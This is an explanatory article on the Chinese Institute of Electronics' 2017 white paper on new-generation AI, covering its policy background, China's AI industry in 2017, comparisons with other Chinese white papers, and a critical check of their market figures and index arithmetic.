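# The Chinese Institute of Electronics White Paper on New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)

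## What is the white paper, who issued it, and what was it responding to?

The *New-Generation Artificial Intelligence Development White Paper (2017)*, in Chinese 新一代人工智能发展白皮书(2017), is a survey report from the Chinese Institute of Electronics, a professional society for electronics and information technology. "New-generation AI" is a Chinese policy term for artificial intelligence built on big data, networks and cooperation between people and machines. The State Council, China's cabinet, used the term in the title of its July 2017 national AI plan.

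Apart from the title and issuer, the white paper's basic publication details are unconfirmed, including the day and place of release, the length and the authors' names. The "2017" in the title may not be the year of release. The institute produced a similar paper with "2020" in its title, and the copy on the website of the AI company SenseTime dated from July 2021, so the 2017 paper could have come out in early 2018. The timing matters because China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ("the ministry" from here on) followed the State Council's July plan with its own action plan in December 2017. A white paper finished that autumn could not have responded to the ministry's plan. Even the link to the State Council's plan rests only on the shared wording and the year, though that is a fairly strong hint.

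### The institute and the weight of its white papers

The institute has its own research staff. *新一代人工智能白皮书（2020年）* (李, 田 and colleagues, 2021), the institute's AI white paper for 2020, lists its contributors' posts on the opening pages. Li Ting (李颋) directed the institute's research and consulting centre, and Ling Xia (凌霞) was deputy director of its AI research office. Tian Feng (田丰), who led the writing group with Li, ran SenseTime's industry research institute. It is unknown whether any of them worked on the 2017 paper.

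The institute also runs a large public event, the World Robot Conference, alongside government. The 2017 programme lists the institute as the conference secretariat (世界机器人大会, 2017). In 2018 the hosts were Beijing's city government, the ministry and the China Association for Science and Technology, the national umbrella body for scientific societies. The institute organised the event with two Beijing agencies, according to *2018世界机器人大会在北京举行* (2018), a news item in the Chinese science journal 科技导报. More than 160 companies exhibited, and over 10,000 teams entered the robot contests. The institute was therefore doing practical work for the ministry and the association by 2018 at the latest, but this does not show that either body supervises it or approves what it publishes.

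It also doesn't give the institute's white papers the force of a government document. The State Council instructed every provincial government and every ministry to carry out its AI plan, in a covering notice at the start of the Chinese text, 国务院's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017). 李 and colleagues offered their 2020 paper to the authorities as reference material for drafting strategy and policy, which officials are free to ignore. A January 2018 paper on AI standards, available in English as CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*, came from a think tank under the ministry itself, a step closer than the institute to the people who write the rules.

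The 2020 paper also had close ties to the industry it assessed. SenseTime co-wrote it, one of SenseTime's founders sat on the expert committee, and the paper thanked Baidu, iFlytek and other AI companies for their support. It scored China's progress in applying AI to industry at 48.7 on its own index, using weights set by company executives, engineers from AI firms and academics. One of the indicators, policy support, can be a count of the policies and laws that favour the industry, so the score can rise when the government issues another policy. The work still has some value, but figures of this sort are closer to an industry's opinion of itself than to measurement. If the institute worked in the same way in 2017, its earlier figures need the same caution.

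### Where "new-generation AI" comes from

The idea behind the title appears in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), a short paper published the year before the national plan. In it, Pan Yunhe, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued that AI had entered a new stage because the world around it had changed. He later sat on the guidance committee for the institute's 2020 white paper.

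Pan began with three failures. In 1973, the Lighthill report in Britain judged much AI research a disappointment. Japan's "fifth-generation computer" project, begun in 1982, had spent 850 million dollars by 1992 without solving its key technical problems. Cyc, an American project begun in 1984 to write down all human common sense by hand, lost ground once search engines could draw on the whole internet. Pan attributed all three failures to a mismatch between AI and the information environment of its day. That explanation fits Cyc well but the other two less well. Pan himself commented on the Lighthill report that AI was still in its infancy, and he concluded from Japan's project that software and innovation should lead and hardware should follow.

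He therefore defines AI 2.0 as a new generation of AI based on a new information environment (the internet, mobile devices, sensor networks, big data) and on new goals, which come from social demand for such things as intelligent cities, medicine and manufacturing. Because this definition distinguishes AI 2.0 from earlier AI by its circumstances, and not by any algorithm or level of performance, planners can apply the term to almost any project. That makes it useful for planning but rather poor as a scientific category.

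The content lies in the five research directions that Pan proposed.

*Big-data intelligence* extracts knowledge from large amounts of data and uses it to make decisions. Pan's example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which learned from human games and by playing itself, and beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. He complained that deep-learning models of this kind are hard to explain and generalise poorly, and wanted research to combine learning from data with explicit knowledge.

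*Cross-media intelligence* combines text, images, sound and video in a single process of perception and inference, much as a person uses sight, hearing and language together. A simple example is a program that writes a description of a video.

*Swarm intelligence* is a misleading English name for what Pan called "crowd intelligence", in which large numbers of people work together over the internet to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. For example, in EyeWire, an online game from Princeton University, 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries coloured in images of nerve tissue from the retina, which helped scientists trace how the cells connect.

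*Hybrid human-machine intelligence* means a person and a machine working as one system that does better than either alone, which Pan shortened to "1 + 1 > 2". His examples include exoskeletons, which are powered frames that a person wears. He preferred this approach to pursuing a machine that thinks like a human because he thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years.

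*Autonomous systems* are machines that perceive, decide and act without an operator, such as unmanned vehicles. Pan contrasted them with robots that imitate living bodies. He noted that the US military had tried a four-legged "mechanical mule" and then gone back to unmanned combat vehicles. He advised Chinese manufacturers to make machinery autonomous and not to focus much on giving it legs.

### The State Council plan

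By July 2017 these directions were national policy. The State Council completed its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, Document [2017] No. 35, on 8 July and released it on 20 July. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an English version by a group of China specialists, the plan lists eight basic theories for Chinese researchers to pursue. The first five match Pan's directions, and the other three are advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. The plan and Pan's paper very likely have a common origin, though the match does not prove that the drafters worked from the paper.

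The five categories also lasted, and the science ministry organised its national AI research programme around them. The ministry's call for proposals for 2020, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, offered about 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks. In some areas, applicants had to raise at least two yuan from other sources for each yuan of state funding.

In 2017, the State Council ranked China second in the world in scientific papers and patents on AI, and considered it a leader in speech and image recognition. It also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far fewer top researchers than it needed. It set goals for three dates, with output targets for both the core AI industry and related industries.

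| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry | over 150 billion yuan | over 400 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | over 1 trillion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |
| Technology | level with the advanced countries | major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | the world's primary centre of AI innovation |
| Law, ethics and safety | first ethical norms and rules in some areas | first system of laws and norms; capacity to assess and control AI security | more complete laws, norms and policies |

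The core industry targets imply growth of roughly 20 per cent a year throughout. The related industries have to grow fivefold between 2020 and 2025, or about 38 per cent a year, and then only double over the next five years. The related-industry targets are about seven to twelve times the core targets, so the total depends heavily on which firms a statistician counts as "related", and sources define that term differently.

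On law and ethics, the State Council mostly ordered preparatory work, including research into civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, and a system for tracing responsibility when AI does harm. It called for a code of conduct for designers and for early safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots, because those uses were already fairly advanced. Supervision would cover the whole process from algorithm to finished product, with one tier holding developers accountable for design and another overseeing use. The State Council gave priority to the effect on jobs in the near term and to social ethics in the long term. It also promised tougher discipline for data abuse and privacy violations, but these provisions don't specify a regulator or any penalties.

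Elsewhere in the same plan, the State Council looked forward to AI that could promptly detect changes in group psychology and help maintain social stability. That aim is relevant to interpreting the privacy provisions.

Under the heading of organisation, the State Council undertook to "support all kinds of think tanks to launch research on major AI questions", which is directly relevant to the institute. It also wanted the media to report progress in AI so that support for the technology would become a consensus across society. As a professional society with a research centre, the institute probably did not need a commission to see an opportunity in this, and a white paper was an obvious way to respond.

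### The ministry's action plan

The State Council left the near-term detail to others. On 12 December 2017 the ministry issued a three-year action plan for the AI industry, covering 2018 to 2020, and gave carrying out the State Council's plan as one of its purposes in the opening of 工信部's *促进新一代人工智能产业发展三年行动计划（2018-2020年）* (2017). It set four tasks:

- develop smart products, among them connected vehicles, service robots, drones and translation systems;
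- strengthen the foundations, meaning sensors, neural-network chips and open-source platforms;
- bring AI into manufacturing;
- build shared support such as training data, standards testing and cybersecurity.

The State Council had set targets in trillions of yuan, but the ministry's were closer to engineering specifications. By 2020, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Chinese speech recognition was to reach an average accuracy of 96 per cent across settings, and 92 per cent from five metres away. Face recognition in complex moving scenes was to identify people correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Translation between Chinese and English was to exceed 85 per cent accuracy. Cloud computing chips were to perform 128 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, with more than one trillion operations a second per watt.

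The best medical imaging system was to detect more than 95 per cent of common diseases in several organs, with a false negative rate below 1 per cent. A system that misses fewer than one case in a hundred detects more than 99 per cent of them, so either the first target is redundant or the two figures measure different things. An outsider could still check the numerical targets in 2020, unlike the goal of being "level with the advanced countries". The numerical targets also fall largely within electronics, the institute's own field.

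## What does the white paper say about technology, industry and policy?

The white paper's contents are unconfirmed. Web searches for the Chinese title and the institute's name found no copy, no table of contents and no later work that quotes it. The searches were limited, so a copy may well exist. Without one, there is no basis for saying how the institute divided up the technologies, which companies it named, what it recommended or whether it covered safety, ethics, law or jobs.

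Neither the State Council plan nor the institute's 2020 paper is a reliable guide to what the 2017 white paper says. The institute may have repeated the plan, added to it or disagreed with it. It wrote the 2020 paper with a company, and the industry was changing quickly between the two papers.

Other sources describe the Chinese AI industry of the time, including a long feature on China in the *Artificial Intelligence White Paper 2019* from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government body. The agency drew on public company information and on surveys by Tencent, LinkedIn and others, so the feature is useful background. However, some of it is what companies chose to publish about themselves, and it is not evidence of the institute's views.

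### The industry in 2017

In November 2017 China's science ministry chose Baidu to lead development in self-driving vehicles, Alibaba in smart cities, Tencent in medicine and iFlytek in speech recognition. IPA sorted the four companies' products into three layers: infrastructure (chips), technology (platforms on which developers build) and applications (products that businesses and consumers use).

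| | Infrastructure | Technology | Applications (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | chip for its DuerOS voice system | PaddlePaddle and BML machine-learning platforms | Apollo self-driving software, speech recognition |
| Alibaba | none | PAI and DTPAI data and learning platforms | City Brain for managing cities, voice assistants |
| Tencent | none | Tencent Cloud, Angel and NCNN | image recognition, a Go program |
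| iFlytek | speech-recognition chip | open platform for developers | education software, translation devices |

The first column has few entries, which fits the State Council's admission that China was weak in high-end chips. Some of these companies were entering the chip business through investment. Alibaba invested in two Chinese chip start-ups, Cambricon and DeePhi, in August 2017, and iFlytek had backed Cambricon a year earlier.

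The division into layers is partly subjective, however. Tencent Cloud appears under technology, but an analyst who counted cloud computing as infrastructure would fill one of the two empty cells. If the institute used a similar scheme, its picture of China's strengths would have depended on how it defined the layers.

Tencent's research institute counted 592 AI companies in China at the end of June 2017, compared with 1,078 in the United States. The United States had more companies in most fields, but China had more in robots and speech recognition. In drones, the Shenzhen company DJI held about 70 per cent of the world market.

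### What worked and what didn't yet

Speech recognition was among the most mature technologies. The usual measure is the word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong. IBM's rate on recorded English conversation fell from 43 per cent in 1995 to 15.2 per cent in 2005 and 8 per cent in 2015. Microsoft reached 5.9 per cent in October 2016, about the level of a professional transcriber.

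Chinese systems had made similar progress, but noise still made them much less accurate. Unisound, a Beijing speech company, recognised Chinese with about 96 per cent accuracy in quiet surroundings but only about 80 per cent in noise. It had therefore already matched the ministry's 2020 target in quiet conditions, and most of the remaining work was on recognising speech in noisy places such as kitchens, cars and streets.

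Robots that handle objects were much further behind. Amazon ran a contest for robots that pick goods from warehouse shelves, and the best picked about 30 items an hour in 2015, 100 in 2016 and 120 in 2017. A person picks about 400. The robots also made mistakes about 16 per cent of the time, even though the organisers had simplified the job by limiting the goods and the working area.

### Two applications: driving and medicine

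A self-driving system has to recognise the car's surroundings, decide what to do and control the car. City streets are too varied for engineers to write a rule for every situation, so most developers trained systems on examples, chiefly for the recognition step. Baidu offered its Apollo software as a platform for other developers. UISEE, a start-up founded in Beijing in 2016, ran driverless vehicles at Guangzhou airport and at a commercial complex in Hangzhou, restricted sites where driving is much easier than on open roads.

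Regulation of self-driving cars lagged behind the technology. In July 2017 Baidu tested a self-driving car on a public road without permission, and the police penalised the company. Five months later Beijing's city government introduced rules for road trials. IPA took this as a sign of official support for the technology, which seems right. But the rules are not much evidence that the cars were safe, since a city can permit trials because their safety is still unknown.

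The best-known Chinese result in medicine came in August 2017, when a robot from iFlytek and Tsinghua University passed the written part of the national examination for doctors. The system had learned from a large body of medical material and answered by analysing each question together with its choices. This was impressive, but a multiple-choice question supplies the relevant facts and lists the correct answer among the choices, while a doctor usually has to find both.

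An American company, Viz.ai, offered evidence closer to hospital work when it sought approval for software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. It compared the software with two specialists on 300 scans and reported that the software alerted a stroke doctor sooner when it flagged a possible blocked vessel. The test was small and came from the company selling the product, but the speed of the alert matters to patients. Any benefit the institute claimed for medical AI in 2017 would need at least this kind of support.

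Chinese companies were also selling AI for finance, security, home appliances, transport and shops without staff.

### Policy, and the institute's possible part in it

In October 2017 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, invited applications for 2018 subsidies that would support the State Council's goals. Eligible AI projects included deep-learning chips, open-source platforms, face and speech recognition, drones and robots. The commission published no amounts, but IPA guessed that each company would receive between a few million and a few tens of millions of yuan.

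Local governments supplied much of the practical help, including tax relief, offices, financing and test sites for vehicles, and competed with one another to attract successful companies. Advice on how to enforce the State Council's vague privacy provisions would have been more useful than a recommendation to "support the industry", which would have added almost nothing to this help.

The institute may not have pressed such a point. Chinese officials consulted companies so widely that, in the Japanese agency's view, government and business were in effect writing AI policy together. Professional associations also took part. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, Uber's study for the US National Intelligence University, describes China's scientific associations as closely tied to the Communist Party and as helping to carry out national strategies by bringing government, industry and universities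 together. If that description fits the institute, its recommendations probably supported the national plan more than they criticised it. This is a guess about the institution, and the white paper's text could prove it wrong.

IPA judged that Chinese theoretical research on ethics and safety had only just begun and that practical work was still to come. It expected China to need until at least 2030 to meet the State Council's goals for AI law and ethics. A substantial chapter on these subjects would therefore have made the white paper unusual for its time.

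## How was it received, and how does it compare with other Chinese AI white papers?

The only possible trace of the white paper in anyone else's work is a set of market figures in a local government document. On 30 June 2018, a research group guided by Beijing's economy and informatization commission published *北京人工智能产业发展白皮书*, a white paper on the city's AI industry. It put the core AI industry in 2017 at over 37 billion dollars worldwide and about 5.6 billion in China, and expected these to reach over 130 billion and over 22 billion in 2020. It credited the figures to "public data" from the Chinese Institute of Electronics.

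The Beijing group didn't name the 2017 white paper. It is a plausible source because the date, the subject and the phrase "core industry" all fit, but the institute could have published the same numbers elsewhere. Even if the figures do come from the white paper, its influence here was modest. The group used them to show that the market was growing, and took its count of AI companies from an alliance of angel investors.

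Five web searches in Chinese found no other citations of the white paper by the press, scholars or local governments. The searches didn't cover news archives or the main English studies of Chinese AI policy, so the white paper's reception abroad remains unclear. It is also unconfirmed whether the institute issued a list of ten promising AI technologies dated August 2018.

At least one foreign firm, the consultancy L.E.K. (2019), noticed a competing document, the January 2018 white paper on AI standards. In a passage on national AI strategies, L.E.K. described it as an important strategy guiding the Chinese industry and named it ahead of the State Council's plan. That description is generous, since the white paper was a think tank's survey with no legal force. Outsiders could easily mistake a white paper for policy, so a mention abroad would not prove that officials in Beijing paid attention.

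### Who wrote the other white papers, and for whom

*中国人工智能创新应用白皮书* is the closest match in date and type of author. Another learned society, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, published it in November 2017 with the consultancy Roland Berger. They also opened with the State Council's plan, then four months old, but they wrote for companies. They assessed how ready each industry was for AI, described 80 uses in 20 industries and ended with advice for companies. They drew on their own projects and on interviews with start-up managers, company managers and AI developers.

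The standardization white paper had a narrower purpose. In CSET's translation, it described standards and norms as something leading countries compete over, along with core technologies and talented people. It was clearly useful to readers who wanted to influence technical rules.

The institute's 2020 edition was written for the authorities that oversee industry, and the institute was closer to them than its status as a learned society suggests. In a profile at the end of that edition, 李 and colleagues describe the institute's headquarters as a public institution directly under the ministry, which formally makes the institute as close to the ministry as the think tank behind the standardization paper. They also write that the institute has more than 100,000 individual members and is a key support for government functions.

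The fullest of these surveys is *人工智能发展白皮书 产业应用篇*, which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology ("the Academy"), a research body under the ministry, published with an industry alliance in December 2018. It covers chips and software platforms, then products, then uses in medicine, education, transport, public security, finance and the home.

The Academy was fairly frank about what didn't work. It reported that:

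- people made little use of the voice assistants on their phones;
- many wearable devices met no real need;
- medical AI products for patients were mostly on trial, too similar to one another and short of what doctors and patients expected;
- new AI start-ups worldwide had fallen from 738 in 2016 to 324 in 2017.

The 2020 edition has much less of this. Li and colleagues described how AI was entering eight industries, from manufacturing to retail, what benefits followed and how large the market would become in each. Company success stories fill much of the remaining space. The Academy gave officials more information about where public money might be wasted.

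### Safety and jobs

The Academy argued that AI was dangerous because it was too weak to cope with complicated situations, not because it was strong enough to threaten human survival. Its examples were driverless cars in unusual weather, a robot that caused casualties at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, and a Chinese service robot called Xiao Pang ("Little Fatty") that injured someone in 2016. The Academy proposed safety assessments at every stage of a product's life, from design through deployment and upgrades to disposal, covering risks from data, algorithms and platforms.

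This fits the accidents it listed, but is too narrow as a general account of AI risk. A system can also do harm by working well for someone with bad aims, and this problem gets worse as systems become more capable. The Academy relied on its view that "strong AI", meaning a machine as flexibly intelligent as a person, was far off, but a safety policy should not depend on that forecast.

Its section on policing has another gap. During the October 2017 national holiday, police used face recognition on Tiananmen Square. The system raised more than 90 alerts, police checked more than 60 people, and more than 50 of the matches were correct. The Academy contrasted this with London, where only two of 104 alerts were accurate matches. It treated these numbers as a measure of the technology's usefulness and did not discuss what happened to the roughly ten people whom Beijing police appear to have stopped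 by mistake.

In the institute's 2020 edition, safety mostly means protecting systems and data. The Chinese word 安全 covers both "safety" and "security", and the recommendations lean towards security. They cover defending cloud platforms, securing connected devices, and protecting personal and commercial information. The institute also asked for early safety standards for intelligent robots, and for testing and supervision of the applications that run on robots and connected cars. It did not propose anything like the Academy's assessment across a product's whole life.

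The two bodies also differed on jobs. The Academy cited an Oxford University study that found more than 700 occupations that machines could replace, warned that doctors and teachers would also be affected, and recommended retraining. In 2020 the institute described replacing people with machines in analysis, control and coordination as a way to cut management costs, and its recommendations included nothing for the people replaced.

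### An arithmetic problem in the 2020 edition

The 2020 edition's score of 48.7 comes from an index of twelve indicators in four groups. The score is the plain average of the twelve indicator scores, which add up to 584.6, although the institute stated that it had applied its expert panel's weights. With those weights, the score would be about 43.

| Group of indicators | Weight set by experts | Average score | Share of the published total |
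|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capability (networks, data platforms, cloud use) | 34.2% | 49.0 | 25% |
| Spread through industry (AI companies, solutions sold, smart devices) | 31.7% | 27.9 | 14% |
| Innovation (patents, papers, researchers) | 22.6% | 50.7 | 26% |
| Sustainability (policy support, state funds, investors) | 11.5% | 67.3 | 35% |

Government support and investment contributes the most to the published score, although the experts considered it the least important group. The group that best shows whether businesses were using AI contributes the least. The separate scores for agriculture (29.7), industry (54.8) and services (61.6) are also plain averages. The error makes the country look better, but there is no sign that it was deliberate.

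The institute gave the region around Beijing a score of only 45 for policy support, compared with 87 for China as a whole. The Beijing white paper, by contrast, had claimed that the city had a clear advantage in AI policy.

Some of the 2020 edition's market forecasts are plainly wrong and seem not to have been checked against other figures before publication. It forecasts that the market for intelligent video security systems will exceed 500 trillion dollars by 2025, several times the output of the world economy. The Chinese figure may contain a stray 万 ("ten thousand"), without which it would be 50 billion. Another forecast puts personal health management at 10 trillion dollars in 2025, more than the whole world spent on health care in 2019.

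### Testing the market figures

The forecast that the Beijing group credited to the institute has a smaller problem of the same kind. The group gave average annual growth of 60 per cent for the world and nearly 65 per cent for China, but growing from 37 to 130 billion dollars in three years takes about 52 per cent a year, and growing from 5.6 to 22 billion takes about 58. Each forecast is for "over" the stated amount, so the growth rates could be somewhat higher, and the mistake could be the Beijing group's own.

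The Chinese forecast also looks a lot like a government target. The State Council's 2020 target of 150 billion yuan was worth about 22 billion dollars at the mid-2017 exchange rate of roughly 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The institute may have reached its number independently, but the match is reason for some suspicion.

Other estimates help to test this. The market research company iResearch published its figures in *2017中国人工智能产业报告*. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte used a series from the Academy in *中国人工智能产业白皮书*, and the Academy gave a newer figure in its December 2018 paper. Xinhua reported the highest estimate, from a document released at a robot conference in Suzhou, in *Output of China's AI industry to reach 160b yuan by 2020* (2018). The table converts the institute's dollar figures at 6.75 yuan to the dollar, about the 2017 average.

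| Estimate for China (billion yuan) | 2017 | 2020 forecast | Implied growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| iResearch | 15.2 (forecast) | 34.4 (for 2019) | 50% |
| Deloitte, with the Academy's data | 21.7 | 71 | 48% |
| The Academy, December 2018 | 23.7 | none | – |
| The institute, as credited in Beijing | about 38 | about 149 | 58% |
| Suzhou conference document | over 70 | over 160 | 32% |

The highest estimate for 2017 is more than four times the lowest. The institute's figure is in the upper half of the estimates, around 60 per cent above the Academy's.

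In the last two rows, the Suzhou document's figure for the size of the industry in 2017 is almost twice the institute's, but their forecasts for 2020 differ by less than 10 per cent and are both near the State Council's target of 150 billion. The Academy's series reaches less than half of that. The most likely explanation is that at least one of the two higher forecasts was derived from the target, though two estimates are not enough to show it.

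Revisions explain a little of the spread in the estimates. Deloitte's series gives 14.2 billion yuan for 2016. The Academy's later figure of 23.7 billion for 2017 implies the same 2016 base, since the Academy described it as growth of 67 per cent. So the Academy seems to have raised its 2017 estimate by about two billion yuan without changing its 2016 estimate.

The institute's figures for the world market are less unusual. Its 37 billion dollars for 2017 is about 250 billion yuan, close to Deloitte's 231 billion. For 2020, the institute's figure is 130 billion dollars. Deloitte expected 680 billion yuan, or about 100 billion dollars. The Academy quoted a securities firm's forecast that AI chips would be worth nearly 15 billion dollars in 2020 and make up 12 per cent of the AI market, which implies a total of about 125 billion. L.E.K. is the outlier. It expected growth of 64 per cent a year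 and a market of over one trillion dollars in 2027, which implies a world market of only about 7 billion dollars in 2017.

The institute's figures put China's share of the world's core AI industry in 2017 at about 15 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent in Deloitte's.

### What counts as AI

Most of the disagreement probably comes from differing definitions. For example, the Academy discussed driver-assistance systems, such as emergency braking and parking views, as AI products, and put their worldwide sales at about 30 billion dollars in 2017. The institute estimated the entire core AI industry at 37 billion that year. If that estimate includes driver assistance, only about 7 billion dollars remains for all other AI worldwide. If it doesn't, adding driver assistance would raise the total to about 67 billion, an increase of about 80 per cent.

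The Chinese figures have the same problem. Computer vision, the largest part of the market by the Academy's count, was worth 8.3 billion yuan in 2017. That is 35 per cent of the Academy's total but less than 12 per cent of the Suzhou total. The Suzhou document must have included at least 46 billion yuan of business that the Academy left out. Factory machinery is a likely explanation, since the document appeared at a conference on robots and manufacturing.

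Counts of AI companies vary even more. The angel investors' alliance counted 4,040 in China in May 2018, of which 1,237 had received venture capital, while Tencent counted 592 as of June 2017. Eleven months of growth cannot explain a nearly sevenfold difference. The Beijing white paper's list of AI companies in selected fields includes a maker of smart curtains and a seller of self-service coffee, which suggests that the higher count used a broad definition of an AI company.

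The institute's 2020 forecast can be checked only against an outcome counted the same way as its 2017 figure of 5.6 billion dollars, and the institute's definition is unconfirmed. The choice of definition could easily decide the result. Under the Academy's method, China was on course to miss the State Council's target by more than half, but under the Suzhou method it had already reached almost half the target in 2017.
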